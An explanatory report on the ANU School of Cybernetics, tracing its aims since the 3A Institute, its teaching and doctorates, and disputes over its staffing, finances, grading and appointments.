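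The ambition to found a profession has faded. On its page about the institute, the school writes about the new branch of engineering in the past tense and calls the six themes "the beginnings of a critical practice of engineering". The description of its PhD on TopUniversities, a directory of degrees, refers to "a new approach to engineering". This aim is more modest because existing engineers, lawyers and public servants can adopt an approach, while a new branch needs its own practitioners, standards and employers. But the school still used the older language in 2026, when it described one student's master's work as bringing AI-enabled cyber-physical systems "responsibly and sustainably to scale".

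### What were the three clusters for?

The aims began to change with the plan, which put the institute in a school with two other clusters. The ANU College of Engineering and Computer Science gave each cluster a different purpose.

The 3A Institute was to "complete the mission" by expanding its degrees and short courses and by studying cyber-physical systems where people use them. It was also to lead the creation of similar programs at "educational hubs around the world". There is little sign of these programs, and in 2025 Woroni still described the school's master's as the only one of its kind in the world. However, other universities could be teaching similar material under another name.

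The Systems cluster was mainly for people who already had jobs. The college thought that technology, society and the environment were becoming so entangled that more people needed systems thinking, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. Suppose a government gives driverless taxis free parking in Canberra to reduce private car use. Some people sell their cars, but others stop taking the bus. The bus company loses money and cuts routes, which sends more passengers to the taxis. An official responsible only for parking could easily miss these effects. The cluster would offer such officials short courses, and the college wanted it to become the Australian Public Service's "provider of choice" for systems education.

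Design started from the question "We can build it, but should we?" The institute already asked a similar question under autonomy. The new cluster added a way of teaching, in studios where students, staff and outside partners would work together on real projects in short, intensive bursts. The college expected this to give students experience that employers valued. It said much less about how a studio would decide against building something, which may be unwelcome to a partner who wants it built.

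### Telegraph lines and fish traps

At the school's official launch in 2022, Bell told How that cybernetics offers tools such as "feedback loops" and "circular causality". Circular causality means that two things each cause changes in the other. Bell hoped the school would encourage people to make policy with such loops in mind. Katherine Daniell had said that the tools applied as much to the overland telegraph, the steam engine and Aboriginal fish traps as to new technology.

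An engineer who studied only the wire of the overland telegraph would have missed most of how it worked and what it changed. The line opened in 1872 and carried messages between Adelaide and Darwin, where an undersea cable continued to Asia. Operators had to repeat the messages at stations along the way, and the stations needed water and supplies. Settlers followed, and the town of Alice Springs grew up near one of the stations. The settlements then gave the line more messages to carry, and Aboriginal people had to share their water with strangers.

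The fish traps involve a simpler loop. The number of fish people take this year affects how many return next year, and so how many they can safely take then. Bell had used the traps to explain what she wanted AI to be like, but Daniell lists them as a subject for cybernetics in their own right.

### Is the wider aim clearer?

The wider aim is clearer about method. The phrase "new branch of engineering" didn't explain what the new engineers would do differently, so the institute had to use its questions to explain it. Cybernetics has a central idea, feedback, and a literature going back about 80 years. A student who meets an unfamiliar system can begin by asking what it senses, what it acts on and how the results come back to it. The wider subject also includes important systems that aren't mainly about AI. Bell's example was supply chains, which most Australians noticed only when the pandemic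 interrupted them.

But the wider aim makes it less clear what belongs in the field. In the same interview, Bell spoke of complex systems with "computation at their core", which fits a driverless taxi but not a fish trap. The school's own definition includes human cultures, so it excludes very little.

It is also harder to tell whether the school is succeeding. Observers could look for employers and professional standards in a new branch of engineering, but an approach to technology has no obvious equivalent. The school says that cybernetics "prevents the unintended consequences" of emerging technologies, but no method can promise that, and consequences that never happened would be difficult to count. Bell acknowledged part of the problem at the launch, when she said that people who practise cybernetics needed to do better at studying metrics.

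The change therefore made it easier to explain what students learn but harder to judge the school's results. The difficulty in judging results is probably more important, because the school depends heavily on university funding and has to justify it.

### What has the school taught?

The main program is still the Master of Applied Cybernetics, which the institute piloted in 2019. It reached its sixth year in 2024, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *2024 Pause* (2024). Woroni reports that the year-long program has four subjects and costs Australian students $37,710 and international students $53,370, although most students receive tax-free scholarships of $34,000.

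In 2025 the degree passed a review and gained accreditation for another five years. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) quotes comments from the review calling the course "absolutely exemplary" and saying that more universities "ought to be teaching this". It doesn't name the reviewers or mention any criticisms, so the renewal is better evidence of the degree's quality than the praise.

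The program has stayed small. By mid-2026 it had enrolled 121 people and produced 89 graduates, according to internal figures that The Hare Report, the newsletter of education journalist Julie Hare, obtained from a whistleblower. Its article *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style* puts the dropout rate at 30%, but the 32 people who had not graduated are 26% of the 121, and some of them may still be studying. The same figures show 15 students enrolled that semester and another eight who were active but not enrolled. If the 121 includes those 23, only nine people have left without the degree, or about 9% of those who have finished or left.

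The Department of Defence and the Commonwealth Bank have helped fund the master's. This is some evidence that employers value the training, though an employer can fund a program without hiring its graduates.

Short courses reach many more people. The school says hundreds took part in its courses in 2025, many of them public servants, which fits the plan for the Systems cluster. The public service employs more than 180,000 people, so this enrolment shows demand but not that the school has become its main training provider. Woroni reports that each short course with a formal credential costs $2,310.

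The school also teaches the public how AI works. In 2025 it introduced My First LLM, a hands-on workshop about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It ran the workshop for teachers, high school students, public servants and visitors to the SXSW festival in Sydney. Similar sessions continued in 2026 as LLMs Unplugged. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do Australians use AI?* lists one for a Year 5 class at a Canberra primary school and another for political scientists.

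At the same festival, the school launched its Cybernetic Studio, a creative research space meant to make computing something people can see and touch. It is quite different from the studio in the 2020 plan, which was a model for teaching across the college.

The school was late to start teaching undergraduates. In 2024 it won an internal grant to develop undergraduate teaching, and in 2025 it delivered six short offerings through an interdisciplinary program at ANU. Undergraduates bring in much of the fee income at a typical Australian university, so their absence helps explain why the school earned so little.

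### The first doctorates

Lorenn Ruster and Ned Cooper were the first two graduates of the school's PhD program, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026). Ruster studied how entrepreneurial organisations can build responsible practices into their use of AI. Cooper studied how people outside the technical teams might take part in developing machine learning. He spent time at Google during his research and then took a postdoctoral position at Cornell University.

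Both theses are about AI and would have suited the 3A Institute as well as the school. The school's wider aims seem to have affected its public work and historical research more than these first doctorates.

The PhD program has been slow to produce graduates. Five students started when the institute first offered the degree in 2020, but at most one of them was among the first two to finish, because Ruster, one of those two, started in 2021. The school says that many of the others are close to finishing. Applicants must first complete the school's own master's. This gives every doctoral student the same grounding, which is useful in a field with few textbooks. But it limits the pool to graduates of a program that takes at most 20 people a year, and few of them arrive with serious training in a rival approach.

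### Too many staff for too few students?

In 2025 Woroni published *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, an article critical of the school. ANU asked the newspaper to retract it. Woroni kept the article but amended it in January 2026, and apologised for failing to put claims about scholarships, staffing ratios and appointments in context. It had originally reported that the school had the highest ratio of staff to students on campus and that all its students had scholarships. It changed "the highest" to "among the highest" and "all" to "most".

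The article mainly compares 28 academic staff with 15 PhD students, which is somewhat unfair because it leaves out the master's students the same staff teach. The Hare Report's figures allow a better comparison. In 2023 the school had the equivalent of 28 full-time students and 18 full-time academics, or about 1.6 students for each academic. The School of Computing had about 1,700 students and 90 academics, or about 19 for each, a difference far too large to be explained by rounding.

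The Hare Report also describes confidential financial documents, which give 2023 figures for Cybernetics and Computing and compare them with the School of Music:

| School | Students | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Result per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | 28 | 0.26 | 7 | $228,000 loss |
| Music | 138 | 3 | 6 | $22,000 loss |
| Computing | 1,700 | 60 | 35 | $15,000 surplus |

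The loss per student overstates the cost of teaching the master's and PhD students, because the school's staff also did research and ran short courses and public events. Even if only a quarter of the expenses went on those students, the cost would still be about $60,000 per student, against revenue of about $9,000.

Speaking to The Hare Report, a former senior academic defended such subsidies in principle. ANU sets budgets for colleges rather than schools, so a profitable school can support one that is strategically important. That is a good reason not to close a school merely because it loses money, but a weaker defence of a loss this large, unless the school is going to grow or its research and public work are unusually valuable.

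### The grades

The school has also been criticised for its marking. An anonymous whistleblower told Hare, then writing for the *Australian Financial Review*, that 91% of the grades the school awarded from 2019 to 2024 were high distinctions, the top grade at ANU. Another 7% were distinctions and 2% were credits, with no passes or fails. All 16 students in the first class received high distinctions. Woroni and The Hare Report both repeat the figures, but neither provides independent support because the figures come from the same whistleblower.

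The editor of the news site Region Canberra filed a freedom-of-information request, *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board* (Fenwicke, 2025), asking ANU for its academic board's communications about the marks and for the school's staff and student numbers. In November 2025 the university sent a notice of practical refusal, which under Australian law gives the applicant a chance to revise a request before the agency refuses it. ANU received no reply within 14 days and treated the request as withdrawn.

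ANU told Woroni that small cohorts "often have higher grades". This could explain one unusual year, but it is a poor explanation for six years and probably several hundred grades. Careful selection might explain more, although the institute deliberately gave less weight than usual to academic credentials when it chose its first students. Woroni's argument that marks normally follow a bell curve isn't decisive either, because most students should do well if teachers set a standard and help every student to reach it. But when nine grades in 10 are the highest available, an employer or a PhD selection panel can learn very little from them. In its account of the 2025 review, the school doesn't mention whether the reviewers looked at the grades.

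### Professors and research

Woroni also reported that some staff had become full professors within a few years, without a PhD, much research or experience supervising postgraduates. ANU replied that the appointments had followed all relevant procedures, but this does not address whether the criteria were right.

A school that wants to connect universities with industry and government has good reason to hire people whose expertise comes from practice. The Hare Report says that six of the teaching staff lack PhDs and that this breaks a rule requiring teachers to hold a higher degree than the one they teach. The national Higher Education Standards Framework also accepts equivalent professional experience. It is harder to decide whether such people should be professors, a rank that normally signals a record of research.

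Woroni claims that the school "produces little research" but gives no count of publications. The Hare Report, though otherwise highly critical, says that many of the academics have substantial research careers. Some of that work presumably predates their arrival. Evidence of research at the school includes a fellowship from the Australian Research Council, work on water governance and a contribution to the first *International AI Safety Report*. The school's review of 2025 gives much more space to workshops, talks, media commentary and exhibitions than to scholarly publications, but a year-end review is publicity, so this is only weak evidence for Woroni's claim.

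### How much did the school lose in the cuts?

Staff in the college asked Woroni to add that Cybernetics, like many other parts of ANU, had suffered substantial budget cuts. The university told Senator David Pocock, in an answer quoted by The Hare Report, that the school had made the largest budget cut of any academic unit in the college and had reduced its headcount by about 30%. ANU's *FAQs* on its savings program say that the college would meet its 2025 target through vacancies, retirements and other departures.

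The whistleblower's figures show a smaller reduction of 21%, from 38 full-time-equivalent staff in 2023 to 30 in September 2025. The two numbers may differ because one counts people and the other counts full-time equivalents, or because they cover different dates. According to the whistleblower, the school lost 12 of its 20 professional staff while its academic staff grew from 18 to 22. Computing lost 22 of its 90 academics over the same period and kept all 23 of its professional staff. If these figures are right, the cuts to Cybernetics did not reduce the number of academics per student, which was the critics' main complaint.
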